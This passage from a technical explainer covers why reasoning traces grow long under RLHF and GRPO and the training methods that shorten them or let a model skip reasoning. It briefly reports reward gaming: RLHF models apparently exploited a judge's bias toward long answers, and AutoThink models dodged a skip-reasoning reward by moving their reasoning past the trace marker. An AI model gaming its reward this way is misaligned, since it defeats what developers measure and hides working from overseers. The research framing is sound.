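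Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest when the ranking was corrected for length. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers. The finding also makes the win rates in *A Long Way to Go* weaker evidence, because they came from the same kind of automated judge and were not corrected for length.

### Does the bias persist?

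Length bias has become weaker and less uniform, and in some reward models it has reversed, which suggests that efforts to remove it may have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to a GSM8K problem over an incorrect one, with some solutions rewritten to be two to three times longer. An older reward model chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose, but only 50% of the time, which is chance level, when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise, with 75 to 85% accuracy against 56 to 71% when it was verbose.

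Others still favour longer answers. In *PIKA* (2025), a recent reward model scored five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It picked the longest for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with about 20% if length made no difference. The correlation between length and score was mild, at 0.31. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five reliably chose a complete answer over a version shortened by cutting real content.

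A bias toward long answers is hard to measure because longer answers can also contain more relevant content. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges graded answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher because they met more of the criteria. For a typical question, the correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74, which could be mistaken for a strong length bias. However, one family of models averaged 0.875 with answers of about 230 characters, and another averaged 0.868 with answers of about 520.

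Scoring answers against a checklist can also reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which responses grew longer during reinforcement learning even though the reward came from a checklist rather than a preference-trained reward model. On that checklist, 90.2% of the points were for things an answer should contain, and a longer answer has more chances to contain them. The paper also cites two methods that removed length bias so bluntly that they more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

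### Longer explanations are not longer reasoning

A reward model scores finished text, and the score doesn't depend on whether an explanation helped produce the answer. Suppose a model gives the right number and then adds two hundred words on how to get it. A reward model with a length bias will score this above the number alone, though the added steps came too late to affect the answer. RLHF can therefore teach a model to explain at length without teaching it to reason before it answers. Some of the extra text may still come before the answer and help produce it.

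Developers of a reasoning model can apply the preference reward to the answer alone and leave out the reasoning trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for helpfulness when it trained R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The helpfulness reward model scored only the text after the trace, and DeepSeek chose that model's training pairs so that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long. A separate reward model for safety did consider the trace, but the traces grew long under a different reward.

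### How reasoning grew in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on sample solutions. A response earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason first and then answer. The prompt didn't specify how long the reasoning should be, and the reward didn't depend on its length.

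The model's average response nonetheless grew steadily over 10,400 training steps, and it came to write hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It checked its work and tried other approaches more often, and its use of the word "wait" jumped at one point in training.

A reward for correct answers can indirectly lengthen reasoning. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of its short attempts and 30% of its long ones. Training reinforces the reasoning that preceded a correct answer, which is more often long, so the model's next attempts will be a little longer on average.

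At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both response length and accuracy jumped. This was the clearest sign that the model was using the extra length. A response that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably been cutting off attempts that would have reached a solution.

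### The length bias in GRPO

The algorithm that DeepSeek used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), may also have contributed to the growth. For each question, GRPO does the following:

1. The model writes a group of responses, 16 in the case of R1-Zero.
2. A program gives each response a reward r, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the response's advantage A.
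4. It makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more probable, and those in responses with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage is the distance from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 8 of 16 responses are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct response then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one an advantage of −1. Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

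$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)$$

Here G is the number of responses in the group, and |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. It starts at 1, and clipping keeps the objective from increasing further if ρ moves far from 1 in a single update.

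Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that, as a side effect, the factor 1/|o_i| makes training discourage long wrong answers less than short ones. The factor spreads each response's advantage evenly over its tokens, so a penalty of −1 becomes −0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 per token in one of 1,000. On problems that the model keeps getting wrong, its failed attempts will therefore tend to get longer.

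Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones, because each token gets +0.01 in a 100-token answer but only +0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO also divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where averaging over chunks of text is harmless because the chunks all have the same length. In reinforcement learning, lengths vary. Projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in response length with PPO, apparently confirming it with a different algorithm, had used code with this bias.

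The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead, so every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gave extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the responses solve.

The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

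### Useful computation or an artifact?

Responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. The experiment suggests that early growth came with better answers, while much of the later growth under GRPO was an artifact of the bias that mainly lengthened incorrect responses. But the model was several hundred times smaller than R1-Zero, and nobody has published a run of R1-Zero with the bias removed.

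R1-Zero's training may not have had this bias. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit and doesn't divide by its length, though the formula may simplify what the code did. The paper mentions another possible influence on length, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. PPO usually applies this penalty at every token, so it adds up over a long response and may hold length down. GRPO handles the penalty differently, so switching from PPO to GRPO could let responses grow longer.

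*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias in GRPO is fairly unimportant, because the push towards short correct answers roughly balances the push towards long wrong ones. On this account, responses get shorter when the model's accuracy is high and longer when it is low. The paper finds a stronger bias in GSPO, a later algorithm that works with the probability of whole responses.

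Wrong answers do tend to be longer than correct ones after GRPO, as *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found with a small Qwen3 model. But wrong answers are often longer before GRPO too, so this is weaker evidence of GRPO's effect than it seems. In a small comparison in *R²PO* (2026), a model's wrong answers to GSM8K problems averaged 281 tokens before training and its correct ones 212. After 100 steps of GRPO, the wrong answers averaged 295 tokens and the correct ones still averaged 212. This fits what Liu and colleagues predict, but most of the gap existed before training.

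Wrong answers tend to be longer partly because hard problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) also found that reasoning models switch approaches more often in wrong answers, dropping promising ideas before working them out; each switch adds tokens.

GRPO doesn't always make responses longer, either. Algorithms in its family can shorten or lengthen them, depending on the task and the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), standard GRPO shortened responses almost to zero length on questions about audio, because a terse answer with no written reasoning could earn the reward. With a different reward, which also scored the reasoning but didn't penalize length, responses grew out of control without a matching gain in accuracy.

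The "aha moments" that attracted attention in R1-Zero deserve similar skepticism. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a pattern learned in pretraining, and how often the pattern appears is a poor measure of how much it helps.

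On the whole, the evidence suggests that traces on hard problems are long mainly because the extra computation is useful. R1-Zero's accuracy rose as its traces grew longer, and He and colleagues found that reasoning models did far worse on mathematics without their traces. The bias in the objective is a good explanation for some of the excess length, especially in failed attempts.

### Overthinking easy questions

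The excess is easiest to see on questions that need no reasoning trace. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3. It reached the right answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, solving the problem 13 times in all. Along the way it counted objects, checked the result by subtraction, and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals.

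Researchers call this overthinking. To measure it, Chen and colleagues ran QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of math problems, from elementary school level (ASDIV) to competition level (MATH500), and split each response into separate solutions. The table compares R1 with Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model that gave one solution per problem.

| Problems | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | R1 accuracy | R1 tokens | R1 solutions per problem |
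|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 95.6% | 166 | 97.1% | 845 | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | 92.6% | 220 | 96.4% | 1,056 | 4.3 |
| MATH500 | 75.4% | 553 | 96.4% | 2,704 | 4.3 |

R1 wrote about five times as much as Llama on all three sets. Its accuracy was 21 points higher on the hardest set but only 1.5 points higher on the easiest. The models differ in other ways too, so these gaps don't measure exactly how much the reasoning helped, but they suggest that most of the extra text achieved little on easy problems.

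In more than 92% of responses that contained the correct answer, the first solution already had it. Some checking is still worthwhile, because nothing guarantees in advance that the first solution is right, and in the remaining cases a later one was the first to succeed. It is harder to justify checking easy problems more than hard ones, yet within MATH500, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest. The second solution often repeated the first one's method.

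Long answers to easy questions may result from how GRPO calculates the advantage. If all 16 responses to an easy question are correct, each one's reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training on that question therefore doesn't favor a correct answer with 39 tokens over one with 901. Meanwhile, training on hard questions reinforces the habit of checking, and the model probably carries it over to easy ones. GRPO's length bias is an unlikely cause, because among correct answers it favors short ones.

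DeepSeek tried to limit R1's reasoning on simple prompts through the sample responses it used for training. For simple sums it collected short traces, one of which works out 5 + 4 in three sentences. For messages such as "hello" it included no reasoning, so R1 learned from examples that some prompts don't need any. DeepSeek still reported that R1 reasoned excessively on simple questions.

Models without a separate reasoning trace scored between 81% and 97% on the easy half of *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), although they could still put a few steps in the answer itself. The same models did far worse on the hard half. GPT-4o, for example, scored 95.3% on the easy questions and 9.8% on the hard ones. A developer who removed the trace everywhere would lose most of what reasoning models had gained.

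*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) surveys dozens of attempts to shorten reasoning traces or to have models reason only when a question is hard. Chen and colleagues drew ten responses per problem from QwQ and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest correct response averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. The model already produced much shorter solutions sometimes, so a reward that favored them could make them more common.

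## How do length penalties and learned switches teach a model to skip reasoning?

Length penalties shorten a model's reasoning by giving long responses less reward. Other methods reward a model for leaving its reasoning trace empty when it can do the task without reasoning, or train it to leave the trace empty on request.

### A hard limit

The simplest penalty is a cutoff. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, used GRPO with this reward:

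$$R(Y; L) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens of } Y \text{ contain a correct final answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Y is the whole response, including the reasoning, and L is the token limit, which the prompt also states. If L is 4,000, a correct answer that arrives at token 4,001 gets no reward, just like a wrong one. DeepSeek's cap on R1-Zero's responses had the same effect, but Hou and colleagues set their limit far below the usual length of their models' responses.

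A limit that is too tight can sharply reduce accuracy. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each round, they continued from the version that gave the shortest responses while keeping at least 90% of the original accuracy on older AIME problems. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
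|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The first model is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR is the same model after other researchers trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Only the first model kept its accuracy, probably because the shortening training was also its first reinforcement learning, which would have raised its accuracy anyway. The other two lost 2.5 and 3.2 points, which is a better guide to how much shortening itself reduces accuracy.

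Training a model with a limit on its reasoning works better than cutting the reasoning off during use. In one example, the original model had 2,000 tokens for its reasoning, spent 453 interpreting the problem, and ran out before it found a mistake. After training, the model needed 166 tokens to interpret the problem and got the answer right.

The limit applied only during training, and the models often exceeded it when tests allowed more tokens. The pruned 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned to write less, but it still wrote more on harder problems. It averaged 5,631 tokens on the 2024 AIME, nearly three times its final limit, and 1,938 on the easier MATH-500.

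### A target length in the prompt

A fixed limit doesn't let users choose how much a model writes. Asking for a certain length doesn't work well either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens of reasoning whether the prompt gave it a budget of 1,000 tokens or 32,000.

To train a model to follow such requests, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a sentence to every training problem telling the model how many tokens to think for. They drew the number at random between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

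$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n\rvert$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the length of the response, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the target length scores 0. A correct answer therefore scores higher than any wrong one if it misses the target by less than about 3,300 tokens.

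This reward penalizes responses that are too short as much as those that are too long, so it teaches a model to fill the space on easy problems. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a second version, L1-Max, with a reward that treats the number as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here a correct answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly the maximum length, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter, and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

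Both L1 models started from DeepScaleR. The version with exact targets missed them by about 3% on average on mathematics and by 20 to 40% on other subjects. At targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models' accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than DeepScaleR's when it was forced to stop. L1-Max also beat an ordinary Qwen model of the same size at similar lengths, with 46.2% accuracy against 41.0% at a little over 700 tokens. Reinforcement learning had evidently improved its short reasoning as well as its ability to hit a target length.

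Naver, a South Korean company, trained its HyperCLOVA X THINK model with both length rewards, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). Naver used exact targets for about 300 steps to teach the model to match a given length, then maximums for about 100 steps to teach it to shorten its reasoning where possible. The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### A reward relative to other samples

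The right length differs from question to question, and nobody knows it in advance. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around this by comparing each response with the model's other responses to the same question:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\mathrm{len}_i - \mathrm{len}_{\min}}{\mathrm{len}_{\max} - \mathrm{len}_{\min}}$$

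Len_min and len_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. A correct response gets the length term λ, and a wrong one gets the lower of λ and 0. Moonshot multiplied this term by a weight and added the result to the reward for correctness.

Suppose a model gives correct answers of 200, 400, 800 and 1,000 tokens to one question. The lengths span 800 tokens, so the four length terms are 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5. For a wrong answer of 300 tokens, the formula gives 0.375, but the rule for wrong answers lowers this to 0, so the model gets no bonus for being brief. A wrong answer of 900 tokens keeps its length term of −0.375.

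The 1,000-token answer loses reward only because the group included shorter ones. A correct 8,000-token response to a harder question would get the full 0.5 if it were the shortest in its group. *ERR+* (2026), which describes a similar reward, explains that responses are compared within a group because a fixed penalty per token would be too harsh on hard problems, which naturally need longer responses.

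*ERR+* also points out a weakness of linear formulas such as Moonshot's. If a fifth response in the example were 32,000 tokens long, the terms for the 200-token and 1,000-token answers would be 0.50 and 0.47, so the model would get almost no extra reward for the shorter one. The paper instead uses a curve that flattens at extreme lengths.

Adding a length term also changes what a model learns from easy questions. Under plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question that every response gets right, because the rewards are all equal. With a length term, the rewards differ only because of length. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the weight on the length term cancels out, so on these questions a tiny length penalty can affect training as much as a large one. The four correct answers above would have advantages of about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26 whether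 the weight was 1 or 0.01.

A length reward can also make correct answers less probable. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on two small models built by a single researcher, found that a length reward began to punish long correct solutions once more than two thirds of a group's responses were correct. For example, suppose correct answers earn between 0.5 and 1 depending on length, with an average of 0.75, and wrong ones earn 0. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the group's average is 0.375, and even the longest correct answer is above it. If 12 are correct, the average is 0.56, so a correct answer that earns 0.5 is below average and training makes it less probable. Vollmer fixed the problem by clamping the value.

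Developers disagree about whether to penalize wrong answers more for being short or for being long. In Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), the reward is lowest for short wrong answers, at close to −1, and rises to −0.5 for wrong answers of 3,702 tokens or more. Correct answers lose nothing until they pass 25,600 tokens. This reward encourages the model to keep trying when it is likely to be wrong, whereas Moonshot's formula encourages it to stop.

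Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow learning early in training, so it first trained the model without the penalty and added it later. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it also ran a separate phase with the penalty and a much lower maximum length to produce a model with short reasoning.

### Learning whether to reason at all

These penalties shorten the trace but seldom remove it. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) compared several methods that favor shorter responses, and most of the resulting models still wrote a trace for every problem. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that a model sometimes produces, and a reasoning model almost never closes its trace immediately after opening it.

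A reasoning model can answer without writing a trace if the software closes the trace for it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) did this by filling the trace with a statement that the thinking was finished, while Zhang and colleagues left it empty. With an empty trace, a model with 7 billion parameters was about as accurate on the three easiest levels of MATH-500 as with its usual reasoning, though it had never been trained to answer without reasoning.

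They then trained models to choose for themselves. The aim was to make silent runs as common as possible without letting accuracy fall below that of the original model. They turned this aim and its constraint into a single score for each response:

$$A(x, y) = \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{trace is empty}] + R(x, y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term is the original model's average accuracy on the problem, which they measured before training. The bonus δ for an empty trace was 0.05 in the main experiments. Averaged over many responses to the same problem, silent runs score higher than reasoned ones when

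$$\bar{R}_{\text{silent}}(x) + \delta > \bar{R}_{\text{reasoned}}(x)$$

With a bonus of 0.05, training favors skipping reasoning on problems where reasoning adds less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. Answers given without reasoning must also score above the original model's average.

Zhang and colleagues chose the first token of each training response to make sure the model had responses without reasoning to learn from. Half of the responses began with the marker that closes the reasoning trace, and the other half with a word that usually starts a long trace, such as "Alright". The model wrote the rest. The training objective then corrected for how often the model would have chosen each opening itself. With ordinary GRPO, without this step, the model never learned to skip its reasoning.

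The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training.

| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Silent runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 682 | 309 | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 92.0% | 3,674 | 1,875 | 76.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5% | 55.6% | 10,306 | 8,599 | 6.3% |

The model skipped the reasoning trace on nearly all school problems and wrote one for nearly all competition problems. It had no difficulty labels, so it must have learned to judge difficulty from the text of each problem.

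How often a model skips reasoning depends heavily on the size of the bonus for skipping it. Zhang and colleagues tried several values with a smaller model. With no bonus, it solved 34.8% of the 2024 AIME problems and skipped reasoning on 0.2%. With a bonus of 0.1, it skipped reasoning on 83.5% and solved 26.7%, less than the 29.4% it had solved before training. Part of the reason may be that wrong answers get the bonus too, so if a model would fail a problem with or without reasoning, it scores higher by skipping it.

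A model that leaves its trace empty can still show its working in the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model left the trace empty for nearly all school problems but still wrote 309 tokens on average. It put a short solution in the answer, much as an ordinary model does, and mainly dropped the exploring and rechecking that came before.

### Training in stages

Another method starts from an odd property of models trained on R1's outputs. In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that putting an ellipsis at the start of the trace makes such a model close it early in some runs and reason at length in others. Before further training, the model skipped reasoning about equally often on easy and hard problems. But the ellipsis produced both kinds of response without anyone having to force the first token.

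Their method, AutoThink, uses these rewards:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | +1 | 0 |
| Without reasoning | +2 | −1 |

If a model is right with probability p when it reasons and q when it doesn't, its expected reward is p with reasoning and 3q − 1 without. Skipping reasoning therefore earns a higher expected reward when q is greater than (1 + p)/3. On a problem the model solves 95% of the time with reasoning, that threshold is only 65%, so the model can earn more by skipping reasoning on easy problems even when this makes it much less accurate. On a problem it solves 20% of the time with reasoning, skipping reasoning earns more only if the model is right more than 40% of the time without it.

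Used alone, these rewards made the model reason every time. When Tu and colleagues added a preference for short correct answers, it went to the other extreme and never reasoned. They therefore trained in three stages:

1. They reduced the rewards for whichever kind of response made up more than half of a batch. If 75% of the responses used reasoning, a correct one earned 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong one −0.5 instead of 0.
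2. They removed this balancing and allowed longer responses, so that the model could improve at both.
3. They rewarded shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

On five mathematics benchmarks, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.7%, and its average response fell from 10,633 tokens to 5,108. Without the second stage of training, its accuracy reached only 47.6%. The same training helped DeepScaleR less. Its accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.3% by the end of the second stage, then fell to 55.7% in the third. Tu and colleagues think DeepScaleR had already been optimized so much that little was left to prune.

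They also acknowledge that a model can get around the reward by reasoning after the marker that closes the trace. Their results suggest that most of the reasoning did move into the answer. When they forced the trained model to leave its trace empty, it still wrote 4,722 tokens on average, compared with 5,408 under the standard prompt, and its accuracy fell by only about one point. On the 2024 AIME, it wrote 8,668 tokens after an empty trace. Checking whether a model has stopped writing out its reasoning therefore requires counting all the tokens before the final answer, both inside the trace and after it.

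### Skipping some steps of a task

An AI agent that searches for information has many chances to reason in the course of one task. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptR1*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions that require facts from several documents. The model alternated between reasoning and searching until it was ready to answer. At each point where it would normally reason, it could write "no_think" instead. It earned this reward:

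$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{answer}} \ge 0.6] \cdot 0.2 \cdot r_{\text{answer}} \cdot R_{\text{skip}}$$

The answer reward is the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. R_skip grows with the number of skipped steps, up to 1. The model gets a bonus for skipping only if its answer is good enough, and the bonus can add at most a fifth to the reward.

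On the MuSiQue dataset, the share of skipped reasoning steps rose from 13.02% before training to 50.67% after it, with the same prompt. On three of the other five datasets, it reached 100%. The F1 score on MuSiQue also rose, from 8.41 to 53.42, but most of this gain came from learning to search and answer, since a model with the same training but no reward for skipping scored 48.33. Across all six datasets, the reward for skipping cut reasoning from 102 tokens per round to 31, while the average F1 score went from 59.27 to 60.74. Each dataset had only 128 test questions, so the small gain in F1 may be chance, but the drop in tokens is too large to be.

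The exact share of steps a model skips is less meaningful than it seems, because small changes in the reward can alter it greatly with much less effect on performance. One setting in the reward controls whether skipping the first step or a later one earns more. When Wang and colleagues varied it, the share of steps skipped on MuSiQue ranged from 0% to 97% with no clear pattern, while the F1 score stayed between 47 and 54. When training continued past about 90 training steps, the model kept cutting its reasoning, and its F1 score on MuSiQue fell from above 60 to about 45.

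### Charging less for hard problems

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, tried to keep a model from cutting the reasoning it needs on hard problems. They first measured how often the original model solved each problem and how many tokens it used. A correct answer then earned a bonus multiplied by

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{T\,\alpha}{\tau}\right)$$

T is the length of the response, τ is the original model's average length on that problem, and α is about 0.9 times the original model's success rate on it. A correct answer with no written reasoning gets the full bonus. If the original model always solved the problem, a correct response of average length gets 41% of the bonus. If the original model solved it only one time in ten, the same response gets 91%, so the model being trained has little to gain by writing less.

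After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reasoned in about 20% of its runs on the easiest MATH-500 problems and more than 70% on the hardest. It always reasoned on the 2024 AIME problems. It found a correct answer within three attempts on 56.0% of the AIME problems, up from 46.0%, and used 28% fewer tokens.

Skipping can't explain this gain, because the model didn't skip its reasoning on any AIME problem. A version that Shim and colleagues trained without forced silent runs scored about the same, 57.3%. The result also doesn't show that the method beats ordinary reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model on the same problems, scored 58.0% and used fewer tokens than either version. The forced silent runs saved tokens mainly on easier problems. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school math problems, responses averaged 1,052 tokens with the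 forced runs and 1,652 without. With a larger model, the method made responses on the AIME longer.

### Switches and effort settings

In all these methods the model decides whether to reason, but many developers leave that decision at least partly to the user. Tu and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, which could switch between standard and extended reasoning.

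The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba built such a switch. The company started with a model that already reasoned and trained it further on examples with and without reasoning. A flag in the prompt, /think or /no_think, indicated whether the model should reason. The examples without reasoning kept an empty reasoning trace before the answer, so every response had the same format. Some examples with reasoning had no flag, which taught the model to reason by default.

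Because the model had learned to answer after an empty trace, developers could also turn reasoning off without the flag. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the software inserts the empty trace itself and the model continues from there. Since the software makes the choice in this mode, an answer without written reasoning is not evidence that the model rated the question as easy.

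Alibaba trained only its largest Qwen3 models in this way, then used distillation to teach the smaller ones both modes. It also reports that if the software stops the reasoning partway, the model can answer from what it has written so far, even though it wasn't trained to do this. This lets users limit the number of reasoning tokens.

Newer open models have further settings. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that process images and video, describes a prompt line that sets reasoning effort in Qwen3.8-27B and a flag that turns on reasoning in Google's Gemma 4. The prompt's wording affects accuracy even when the model writes no reasoning. When the prompt asked these models to reason but the software gave them an empty trace, they were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate than with reasoning switched off. They had probably learned to put more working into the answer, or to answer more carefully,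 only when the prompt indicated there would be no trace.

An effort setting differs from a cap on tokens because a model can plan around an instruction it was trained to follow, as L1 does, while a cap may cut off its response. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a total of 256 tokens for each GSM8K problem. The model solved 87.5% with reasoning off and only 18.0% with reasoning on, because 98.6% of the reasoned responses hit the cap. The few reasoned responses that finished were all correct.

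On harder tasks, the amount of reasoning can make a large difference. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that worked together on a simulated bomb, with each agent knowing different things. Teams using Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with reasoning off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. The cap mostly helped teams act before time ran out, but the number of wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

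### When silence earns more

Most of these methods weigh accuracy against length, and a simple calculation captures what they have in common. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each token of reasoning costs c. If a model is right with probability p when it reasons for n tokens and with probability q when it stays silent, its expected reward is p − cn with reasoning and q without. Silence earns more when

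$$p - q < c\,n$$

Training favors skipping the reasoning when the accuracy it adds is worth less than the penalty on its tokens. AdaptThink follows nearly the same rule, but it gives a flat bonus for skipping instead of a penalty for each token.

The following figures are made up to illustrate the rule, with a cost of 0.00005 per token.

| Question | Accuracy if silent | Accuracy with reasoning | Reasoning tokens | Value of added accuracy | Cost of tokens | Higher reward |
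|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96% | 98% | 800 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Silence |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Reasoning |
| Hard, for a stronger model | 45% | 70% | 6,000 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Silence |

The last two rows have the same length penalty and the same accuracy with reasoning, but the model's accuracy without reasoning is higher in the last row. Once that accuracy passes 40%, the model gets more reward for skipping reasoning. If a developer keeps the same length penalty from one model generation to the next, the newer model may therefore skip reasoning on problems where the older one reasoned at length.

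The model may also get more of those problems wrong. In the example, skipping reasoning on the hard question lowers its accuracy from 70% to 45% but raises its expected reward from 0.40 to 0.45. AdaptThink's bonus of 0.05 would not have this effect here, because it can offset only a 5-point loss in accuracy, and the loss is 25 points.

In measured results, the benefit of reasoning outweighs a length penalty on some tasks but not others. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B was about equally accurate with and without reasoning once it had a budget of 2,048 tokens, but it used 744 tokens on average with reasoning and 153 without, so nearly any penalty would favor turning reasoning off. In the bomb task, unlimited reasoning raised success by 39 points. At the penalty used in the table, that gain would justify up to about 7,900 extra tokens per episode.

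The rule treats the choice as all or nothing, although most penalties also reward a model for reasoning a little less. It also assumes that the model has tried both options and that the accuracy of each is known. In practice the model has to estimate accuracy from the question, and unless some training runs force it to answer without reasoning, it might never learn that it can do without the trace. The penalty per token isn't fixed when rewards depend on the rest of the group, and a model can avoid a penalty on the trace by moving its reasoning into the answer. The rule also counts only the trace's effect on accuracy and leaves out any help it gives people in overseeing the model.

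## What does a model trained on another model's outputs learn about showing its work?

Distillation trains one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, wrote. In its simplest form, training makes the student more likely to produce each token of the teacher's text, given the text before it. This training doesn't reward or penalize length, so the student learns how much to write from the examples alone.

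What a student model learns depends on which part of the teacher's output the developer trains it on. A student trained on full reasoning traces learns to write long traces, and one trained on finished explanations learns to explain its answers the way the teacher does. A student trained only on final answers learns to answer without showing its work, even when the teacher needed pages of reasoning to reach those answers.

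### Learning from explanations

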